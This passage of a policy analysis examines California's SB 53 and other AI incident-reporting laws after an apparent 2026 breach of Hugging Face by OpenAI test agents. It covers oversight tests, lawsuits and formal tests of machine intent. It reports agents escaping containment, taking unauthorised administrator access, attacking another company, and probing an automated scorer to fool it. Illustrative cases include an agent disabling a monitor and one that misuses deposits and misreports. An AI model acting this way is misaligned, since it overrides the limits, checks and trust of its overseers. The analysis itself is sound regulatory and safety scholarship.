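### Why some want wider reporting

Senator Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and his judgment of SB 53 changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, and that he had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. By September he believed that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and he told Mission Local that those who had warned of such risks were right and "the critics were wrong".

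Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being proved right, but the bill's text probably supports his claim. The breach arguably fits two entries in SB 1047's incident definition, unrequested autonomous behaviour and critical failure of controls, neither of which required injury or deception. The breach would also have had to demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm, though not a "material" increase, and OpenAI's lawyers could have contested that one remaining condition.

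His allies also regret losing other parts of SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state begin mandatory audits and require companies to take more precautions against loss of control. This is an argument for those parts of the bill, since an incident definition prevents nothing by itself. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the breach that they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

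Kara's brief, published on September 18, makes the broadest case for more reporting. The public learned of that summer's incidents from companies that chose to disclose them, companies that agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. None of the incidents came to light through mandatory reports, although several jurisdictions already required them. GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

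Including near misses would make the bigger difference in California, because SB 53's definition already covers models still in development and its only exemption for tests is a narrow one in the deception entry. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the definition because it caused no casualties, and a near-miss rule would remove that obstacle. But a near miss is harder to identify than an injury, since somebody has to judge what might have happened.

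The brief also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules requiring developers to keep certain data, and a trial of safe harbour arrangements that reward early and candid reports. Safe harbour would partly address the worry that an honest report gives plaintiffs evidence, though how much it helps would depend on whose lawsuits it blocks.

Arnold and Llerena respond to the fear of over-reporting by arguing that a light reporting duty can safely cover many kinds of event. Current laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Legislators could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Developers could also send periodic reports, or a short notice followed by a fuller account, and could anonymise and combine the details for many events.

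The light reporting duty also limits what a wider definition could achieve. Developers submit incident reports confidentially, according to the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A report on the Hugging Face breach would have given officials less information than OpenAI made public. But voluntary disclosure also had limits. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

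### The governor's order

Newsom's office at first dismissed the criticism. A spokesperson told Mission Local in early September that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

On September 18 Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to the state's AI laws by November 16, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. The agency was to consider a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. It was also to consider amendments on auditors based inside the companies and a "kill switch", both similar to measures Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

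The order itself changed no definition and, like SB 53, left "loss of control" undefined. It did set a minimum, since any new wording would have to cover the events of that summer. Such wording is difficult to write. Anthropic's three incidents began with a badly configured test, and the *International AI Safety Report*'s strict definition of loss of control would probably exclude the Hugging Face breach too, because Hugging Face ended it within days.

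Newsom's panel of four experts published its recommendations in mid-November. According to CalMatters, they included reporting more kinds of incidents and shortening the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. By then OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7.

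### A lawsuit built on older law

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Neither cited statute contains an autonomy clause.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. A public nuisance, as IBTimes UK explains, affects a community or a considerable number of people. For the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. He wants a court to order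 OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for every violation.

The penalties are small compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court might count differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The orders Bonta is seeking probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines do.

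Bonta also alleges that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies. This resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, although an internal policy need not be part of that framework. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could become part of the case. But under Snow's reading of the reporting threshold, a claim about a missing incident report would be hard to win.

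OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that the company had responded by, among other things, publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

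A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had filed a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same older statute. Defenders of SB 53 can cite both suits as evidence that the state and the public have other remedies when a narrow reporting rule misses something. But a lawsuit takes months to prepare, and the state needed an investigation to learn of the 80 episodes. OpenAI had made 27 public by the time Bonta sued, according to IBTimes UK.

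### What critics of breadth can still say

The only conditions in SB 53 that the Hugging Face breach clearly failed concern harm. The breach easily met the autonomy wording, since nobody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face and they had broken out of an enclosure their developer built to hold them. The episode is good evidence that SB 53's harm conditions are too strict for a rule meant to give early warning. It is not evidence that phrases such as "evading the control" are too narrow, and a critic can still believe they are far too broad.

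The critic's position becomes stronger if legislators remove the harm conditions, because only the remaining wording then determines which events count. Claude's URL shorteners would count as evasion, and an agent's workaround for a permission error might too. Requiring that the event also demonstrate increased risk would exclude most of these, but the Hugging Face case shows how uncertain it can be whether even a spectacular breach meets that requirement.

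The planning rules also covered the event, because large developers already have to plan for models that circumvent oversight inside the company. If a developer planned badly, a wider incident definition would not fix that. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Her doubt suggests that enforcing the existing duties may be as urgent as requiring more reports.

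Critics make a weaker argument when they say that serious events become public anyway. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach within days of Hugging Face's own announcement. But the Medicare case took about three months to reach the press, and according to Mission Local, a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website became public in September through a Reuters report.

The best remaining argument for narrow clauses is that broader ones could require too many reports. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, which a state office could manage even if every one needed a report. But the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs refer to press reports that several companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If a report costs $20,000 to prepare (an invented figure), 80 cost $1.6 million and 5,000 cost $100 million. The actual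 total would depend on which events the new definition covers. Legislators could estimate it before enacting a definition by applying a draft to OpenAI's cases and to a sample of ordinary agent logs. They would need details that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI has so far refused to give the state.

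## Whether a human-oversight test separates dangerous autonomy from ordinary agents

If legislators loosen the harm conditions after the Hugging Face breach, they will need another way to exclude ordinary agents from the definitions. The human-oversight wording in the clause on unsupervised conduct seems the obvious choice, since a model that robs a bank with nobody watching is alarming in a way that a supervised assistant is not. Whether that wording would exclude ordinary agents depends on what it means and on how closely people supervise those agents, and researchers have only begun to measure that supervision.

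### What each qualifier lets in

SB 53 kept SB 1047's phrase "oversight, intervention, or supervision" but replaced "limited" with "no meaningful", which reverses the effect of "or". On the natural reading of SB 1047, California's attorney general could satisfy the condition if any one of the three was limited. Under SB 53, all three must be missing, so a developer can defeat the condition if any one of them was meaningful.

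New York's 2025 text, as copied in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, mentions only intervention, not supervision. Someone who watches an agent closely, sees nothing wrong and never steps in has supervised it without intervening.

| How people supervise the agent | SB 1047: "limited" | RAISE Act, 2025: "no meaningful human intervention" | SB 53 and its copies |
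|---|---|---|---|
| Someone checks and approves every action | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Someone watches closely but never steps in | Met: intervention was limited | Met, read literally | Not met: the watching is meaningful oversight |
| Someone approves one action in 200 and skims a summary | Met | Arguable | Arguable |
| Nobody knows that the agent is running | Met | Met | Met |
| A criminal directs the agent step by step | Not met | Not met | Not met |

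The table covers only the oversight condition, and leaves aside those about harm and crime.

Lawyers have not always distinguished "limited" from "no meaningful" human intervention. *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes New York's clause as covering conduct with "limited human intervention", perhaps because the firm worked from an earlier draft. The difference matters because customers pay for agents that reduce human intervention, so almost every agent works with limited intervention and the word "limited" excludes very little. "No meaningful" could exclude a lot or a little, depending on what "meaningful" means.

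### Four readings of "meaningful"

Suppose a bookkeeper at a property company asks an agent to clear a backlog of bills. Over 25 minutes it takes 200 actions, such as opening messages, matching invoices to orders and making payments. Early on it asks to use the company's bank connection, and she clicks yes. Later, to cover a shortfall, it moves $9,000 out of an account that holds tenants' deposits and labels the transfer a refund. At the end she skims a short summary in which the agent reports that every bill has been paid. The sum is far below any harm threshold, so the case tests only the oversight condition.

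One reading of "meaningful" is that a person approves each action before it happens. The bookkeeper approved only one action in 200, and the transfer was not among them, so it had no meaningful oversight under this reading. An advantage of this reading is that a log can show whether a person approved an action. SB 833, a California bill on AI in critical infrastructure, took this approach and would have required a human to approve an AI system's plans and actions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The last step listed in LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) is a committee's postponement of a hearing in August 2025.

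A looser reading requires only the power to interrupt. The bookkeeper had that power, because she sat at her desk with a stop button for the whole 25 minutes. But the transfer took about a second, and she did not know it was coming. A court that adopted this reading would probably also require that the person had a realistic chance to use the power, since it is of little use to someone who learns of the action afterwards.

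"Meaningful" could also require that the person know roughly what the agent is doing and why. The bookkeeper's oversight fails this test because the request for bank access didn't mention deposits. This reading is probably closest to the ordinary sense of the word, but it is the hardest to apply because it depends on what the screen showed and how she understood it.

Finally, human review after the agent acts might be enough. If the bank can reverse the transfer and the agent keeps a full log, a careful check that evening would correct a mistake, but skimming the agent's own summary would not. Review cannot undo an irreversible act, so this reading suits bookkeeping better than surgery or explosives.

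The same 25 minutes therefore count as supervised under the loosest interruption reading but unsupervised under the approval and understanding readings. Under the review reading, it depends on how carefully she read.

### How people supervised agents in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API it could see only single tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data, so a Claude model classified it.

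Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, but says experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

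The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. When staff checked the classifier used for these estimates, it was nearly always right when it detected no human involvement, but it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, though it warns that customers may review an agent's work in ways it cannot observe.

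A human in the loop may not understand what is happening. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, summarises older research showing that people don't always understand permission prompts and pay less attention to warnings that keep coming. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looks at 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, evidently with some overlap, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because these reports concern things that went wrong, they can't show how often approval works.

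An approval rate alone doesn't show whether human reviewers are paying attention. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, reports that 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts are approved. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have the same approval rate. To judge whether reviewers are paying attention, we would need to know what share of harmful requests they refuse, and the published figures don't include that.

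*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines what agents are equipped to do. It covers 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimates use from download counts, which were available for only a minority of the tools. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. The number of tool packages able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

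The study behind these figures did not measure human oversight, although the UK AI Security Institute's summary of it, *How are AI Agents used?*, remarks that agents often act "with minimal human oversight". Stein says that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on its tools, and that a download does not prove that anyone used the tool. The trend is still relevant to the statutes because it may make human review harder. A person can judge a request to send $400 to a named supplier, but a request to use a browser could lead to almost anything, and Stein expects user review of such requests to become arduous.

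By the summer of 2026, some agents no longer relied on a person's approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between giving repeated approvals and trusting an opaque automated reviewer. In August, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that Claude Code's automated reviewer, "auto mode", was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

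An automated reviewer, however good, is not human oversight. A user who replaces her own inattentive approvals with a more reliable automated reviewer may therefore reduce risk while coming closer to meeting the statutory condition.

### How much the qualifier narrows

If meaningful oversight requires a human to approve each action, a large part of ordinary use already lacks it. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, and nobody approves each step of a job that runs overnight. If oversight only requires that a human can interrupt the agent, nearly all ordinary use has it, at least in interactive coding, because the user can stop the agent at any moment and sometimes does. No published figures establish how much ordinary use would qualify if a human must understand what the agent is doing or review its work afterwards.

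By a rough calculation, even a workable oversight test could do little by itself to separate dangerous actions from ordinary ones. On Anthropic's figures, about 27% of all tool calls have no human in the loop. If every dangerous call were among them, an assumption generous to the test, looking only at unsupervised calls would raise the share of dangerous ones by a factor of 1/0.27, or about 3.7. If one call in ten million were dangerous (an invented rate), the share among unsupervised calls would be about one in 2.7 million.

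A test based on consequences could identify dangerous actions far better than one based on supervision. If 0.8% of all calls are irreversible and every dangerous action is among them, looking only at irreversible actions would raise the dangerous share by a factor of 125, to one in 80,000. That estimate is too generous, since a harmful plan may consist of steps that are each reversible. No state's clause mentions irreversibility, either. Lack of supervision is a poor marker of danger because people mostly leave agents alone when the work is safe and dull. Anthropic's examples of highly autonomous, low-risk activity include sending meeting reminders and checking that computer systems are running.

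The listed crimes and the harm floor do most to narrow SB 53's definition, and the oversight qualifier narrows it only slightly further. If legislators removed the harm floor, the list of crimes would be almost the only limit on the definition's scope.

### The rubber-stamp problem

The qualifier can also exclude too much. The agent described earlier collected $1.2 billion through false invoices while nobody watched. A clerk might instead have approved 3,000 invoices with one click on a screen headed "monthly batch". If that click counts as meaningful oversight, the unsupervised-conduct clause no longer covers the theft, although the loss is the same. Unless the model had also evaded control or deceived its developer, the developer might owe the state no report, because nobody was hurt.

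The RAISE Act of 2025 contained a rule that might have helped a little. It attributed harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" to the developer if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. A tired clerk's click is highly foreseeable. But the rule concerned causation, so a court would still have had to find "no meaningful human intervention". *A. 9449*, the New York Assembly bill to replace that text, has no such rule in its definition of catastrophic risk.

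A developer could easily add one approval prompt per session and then state in its safety framework that people supervise its agents. There is no evidence that any company has done this to fall outside the legal definition. Current laws give companies little reason to, since they would gain only a shorter document and, in rare cases, have one fewer report to file. They would have a stronger reason if a state attached a ban or heavy liability to the same wording.

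The loophole is wider for criminals, because SB 53 does not specify whose oversight counts. A hacker who guides a model through an attack on a series of banks and checks every step has meaningfully supervised it. The clause therefore excludes his attack but would cover the same attack by a model acting alone. SB 1047 avoided this problem for critical infrastructure by listing cyberattacks separately, with no condition about supervision. Ordinary criminal law deals with the hacker, and the drafters may have thought that was enough. But the developer's duty under SB 53 to plan for catastrophes doesn't clearly extend to his attack, even though the act's findings list malicious use as a source of catastrophic risk.

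The human-oversight test is therefore fairly good at separating what a model does by itself from what a criminal does with it. Either can be catastrophic, so this is not the same as separating dangerous agents from ordinary ones.

The test also leaves courts to decide how strictly to read "meaningful". Under a strict reading, approval by someone who clicks without understanding doesn't count as oversight, but a great many ordinary agents are then classed as unsupervised. A lenient reading classes fewer ordinary agents as unsupervised but accepts rubber-stamp approval. The strict reading is better as long as the definition keeps its harm floor, because the ordinary agents it classes as unsupervised will still fail the other conditions.

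### Older arguments about the same word

Campaigners and diplomats have argued about "meaningful human control" of weapons since about 2013, when the British group Article 36 took up the phrase. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes raised the problem of rubber-stamp approval early in that debate. Writing for the group in 2016, they argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control.

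Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a fuller account, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

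The bookkeeper's agent fails the tracking condition because it ignored the obvious reason not to touch the tenants' money. It probably fails the tracing condition too, unless a manager knew that the agent could reach that account and accepted the risk. The number of clicks does not affect either result. The account also implies that an agent nobody is watching could be under meaningful human control, if it reliably responds to the right reasons and an informed person answers for it. This is attractive as philosophy, but it would be hard for a developer to apply with 72 hours to decide whether to file a report, because the developer would have to judge how well the system was designed instead of checking who was watching it.

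Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. It concluded from research on human judgment that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Green also argued that such policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and letting agencies shift responsibility to the human overseers. Where a rule restricts only "solely" automated decisions, an agency can escape it by adding a human with only a token role.

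Green studied rules that require human oversight, whereas SB 53 requires none and only uses its absence to define a category. His finding still matters because a developer who points to a human approver is claiming that the human could have caught the problem. Green would require agencies to show evidence that people can perform the oversight before relying on it. The same requirement would suit a safety framework. A company could plant 50 harmful requests among 5,000 ordinary ones and count how many its customers' reviewers refuse. If they refuse only five of the 50, the approvals are not meaningful.

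### The case for a vague floor

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Rebecca Crootof partly defended the vagueness of that phrase. She acknowledged that it had wide support but no agreed content, and argued that its imprecision let states with different aims support one principle and left room for a rapidly changing technology. In her view, existing humanitarian law still gives the phrase a minimum meaning, because no reading of it can permit what that law forbids, such as an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from combatants.

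Part of this argument carries over to the AI laws. SB 53's phrase is clear enough in extreme cases without a definition. Nobody directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI stopped them during the days the attack lasted, so their conduct would be hard to call supervised. An assistant that drafts one email for a person to read and send is plainly supervised. A more precise rule written in 2024 would probably have counted approvals, but by 2026 experienced users were giving those up in favour of monitoring. Anthropic opposes requiring approval of every action, arguing that this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the product that such a rule would slow down, but the research on repeated warnings supports its argument.

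Crootof's floor doesn't carry over as well to SB 53. The laws of war tell a commander what an attack must not do, but SB 53 borrows no comparable rules on what a supervisor of software must do. Courts could look to the duties of employers or doctors who supervise other people's work, but a doctor with one trainee is in a different position from a clerk with an agent that acts eight times a minute.

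The developer also often cannot see who was supervising, even though it has to apply the phrase. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of agent products, describes key aspects of how companies develop and deploy agents as opaque to outsiders. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a commentary on New York's law, recommends risk criteria that take account of autonomy, tool use and the setting in which an agent works, and incident reporting that covers the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. In the bookkeeper's case, her employer has the log of what she approved and the summary she skimmed, but SB 53 does not require her employer to report anything.

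## Whether an intent test can work for a machine

An oversight test depends on who was watching an agent, while an intent test would depend on why the agent, or somebody behind it, acted as it did. A billing agent that charges customers twice in order to keep the money is much more worrying than one that malfunctions and charges them twice by mistake, even if the customers lose the same amount. Criminal courts routinely draw this distinction when judging people, and a requirement of intent can also help a vague law survive in court. But a drafter has to decide whose intent matters, because the company that trained the model, the person who uses it, and the model itself all have a part in what an agent does.

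### Whose intent

A definition could cover only conduct that the developer expected. A company that tested its model honestly and was then surprised by its behavior would have nothing to report. This is fair to the company, but legislators wanted to hear about surprises. A company could also stay ignorant by not studying its models closely.

It is also hard to specify what the developer must know. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository at OpenAI, and on July 4 their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused several evaluations, fixed the flaw, moved to a fresh copy of the repository and restarted its experiments on July 7. By then it had evidently learned that its agents would break into systems they had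 not been given access to, but METR's account does not show that it knew they would attack another company. OpenAI would meet a test that required the first kind of knowledge, but probably not one that required the second.

The developer's state of mind fits more easily into the rules on penalties. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 version of SB 1047, describes how the bill treated developers that wrongly certified a model as safe. A developer that made the error in good faith still complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. A developer whose certification was unreasonable was not protected. The state would therefore have learned of the error, and the developer's good faith would have affected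 only the consequences.

If the law instead required the *user* to intend harm, it would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because nobody asked for the breach. The agents' instructions limited them to one specified software vulnerability. The law would cover only misuse, and little of that if it also required a lack of meaningful supervision, because a criminal who directs a model closely counts as supervising it. It would then cover little more than a criminal who starts an agent on a crime and leaves it to run unsupervised.

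Only the third option, the model's own intent, keeps the clause about autonomy. The table compares the three options on the breach and two invented cases, leaving aside the minimum harm requirement.

| Required state of mind | Hugging Face breach | Billing agent double-charges by mistake | Criminal sets an agent to steal, then leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knew to expect the conduct | Disputed | Excluded | Excluded, unless the developer knew of such uses |
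| User intended the harm | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| Model intended the act | Probably covered | Excluded | Probably covered |

### The mental states hidden in the crime list

SB 53 never mentions a model's intent but arguably requires it. Apart from cyberattacks, its clause on unsupervised conduct covers only what would be a listed crime if a human did it. This comparison to human conduct is common. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025), for example, warns of agents that take "actions that would be illegal if performed by humans". The comparison works well for rules such as speed limits, where only the act matters. But theft requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, and murder requires malice, which in California can be a conscious disregard for human life.

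Suppose an unsupervised agent rations oxygen across a chain of hospitals and cuts the supply to save money, and 60 patients die. A human manager who did this knowing the danger and not caring could be guilty of murder, while one who did it after misreading a chart would be guilty of manslaughter at most. SB 53 lists murder but not manslaughter, so whether the clause covers the 60 deaths depends on what the imagined manager was thinking.

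This problem was smaller in the earlier bills. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any conduct "that would be criminal if done by a human", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version covered crimes of gross negligence as well as intentional ones, so a careless killing could count. SB 53's short list of named crimes makes it clearer which crimes count, but it also makes the model's state of mind more important.

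A court could ignore the mental element and treat any killing or wrongful taking as covered. This reading has some support in the word "conduct", but it would count accidental killings as murder and the double-billing mistake as theft.

Alternatively, a court could infer intent from what the agent did, as juries do with people. For example, it could find intent to steal if an agent invented suppliers, sent their invoices and then deleted the records, but not if the agent only sent every customer the same correct invoice twice.

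Finally, a court could hold that a model has no mental states, so its conduct can never match the listed crimes. The clause would then cover only cyberattacks. A court would probably avoid this result because it would make the legislature's list pointless. Courts seem most likely to infer mental states from a model's conduct, but they would need a method for doing so.

### Ways to decide what a model intended

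In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should mostly stop looking for a machine's intent. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do, they argue, so a law that insists on intent might make the use of these programs immune from liability. Where a rule requires an intention, they would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would instead hold the people who design, maintain and deploy the program to a standard of reasonable care.

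Tort law has long treated someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it, and negligence law ignores what the defendant was thinking. Courts look into a person's actual thoughts mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had some understanding that the statements were threatening, because speakers might otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to a program, because a program has no liberty to protect.

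Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, the double billing would count as theft, since customers predictably lose money when a company overcharges them. That may be acceptable in a lawsuit over who should pay, which is the question they set out to answer. But an incident definition has to distinguish malfunction from evasion, and a presumption that treats every foreseeable loss as intended can't do that.

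Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to recognize a machine's aims in law. They cite experiments on agents that persist in their goals and develop strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when AI conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This doesn't require treating the AI as a person because, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in a summary, the paper separates legal status from attribution, meaning how the law assigns intent and responsibility. A court could therefore call an agent's conduct intentional and hold its developer or user responsible. Weighing these factors would be harder for a compliance officer with 72 hours than for a judge with months.

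Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. It says an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have served the agent just as well, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car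 were certain to burn anyway.

The same test can be applied to evasion. Suppose that an agent restarts a server, and the restart switches off a program that monitors the agent. The log looks the same whatever the reason. The agent gains 10 points for finishing its job and loses 1 for restarting the server. In one case, the monitor blocks a step in the job, so the agent has a 90% chance of finishing with the monitor off and a 20% chance with it on. In the other, the monitor never interferes, but the server is short of memory, and restarting frees enough to raise the chance of finishing from 20% to 90%.

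| Expected score (invented numbers) | Monitor blocks the job | Server is short of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Leave it running | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Leave it running, with the monitor guaranteed to be off | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Did the agent intend to switch off the monitor? | Yes, because 9 is at least 8 | No, because 2 is less than 8 |

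Halpern's version gives the same answers. If restarting had left the monitor on, the agent in the first version would have scored 1 by restarting and 2 by waiting, so it would have waited. In the second version, it would still have restarted.

Critics of evasion clauses want this distinction, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious. The definition also covers steps towards a goal. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that can fetch coffee only if it resists being switched off intends to resist.

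A strict formal test of intent fits the crime list less well, because it leaves out side effects the agent foresaw. Under this test, a model that cuts a hospital's power to get more electricity for its own task would intend the power cut but not the patients' deaths. A human who did that knowing patients would die could well be guilty of murder. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect it to come from a system that is similarly indifferent to people, so the test would exclude the case they fear most.

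Nobody can read a real model's scores directly, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Experimenters guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the model acts differently. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 that a user seemed to be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help.

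The method can show that a program does not have the purpose it appears to have. Researchers trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The program seemed to be after the coin, but when they put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level as before.

The method can also give a doubtful answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the change means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have understood all along, and the new sentence changed how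 it balanced being helpful against being harmless.

The behavioural definition also covers a very wide range of systems, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat would probably qualify, because it stops heating a room that something else is keeping warm. The definition works best for systems that adapt nearly optimally to changes, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent language models do this.

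SB 53's reporting entry on deception uses a proxy for intent, the use of "deceptive techniques" to "subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. An investigator can find traces of a technique such as forging a log entry without determining what the model intended. But "to subvert" still describes a purpose, and investigators of the Hugging Face breach found techniques but no clear purpose of that kind.

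### What the agents in the Hugging Face breach were after

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded that most of the agents seemed to be looking for information about the automated scorer, although early accounts had suggested they were looking for the answers to their test. Many of the tasks could not be solved by the required method, and the agents had already found another way to produce correct answers. They looked for ways to fool the scorer because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

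METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, but had no time to check the results in detail. The system found several motives in most of the agents. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 as seeking credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. For about 60%, it classified understanding the scorer as the main motive.

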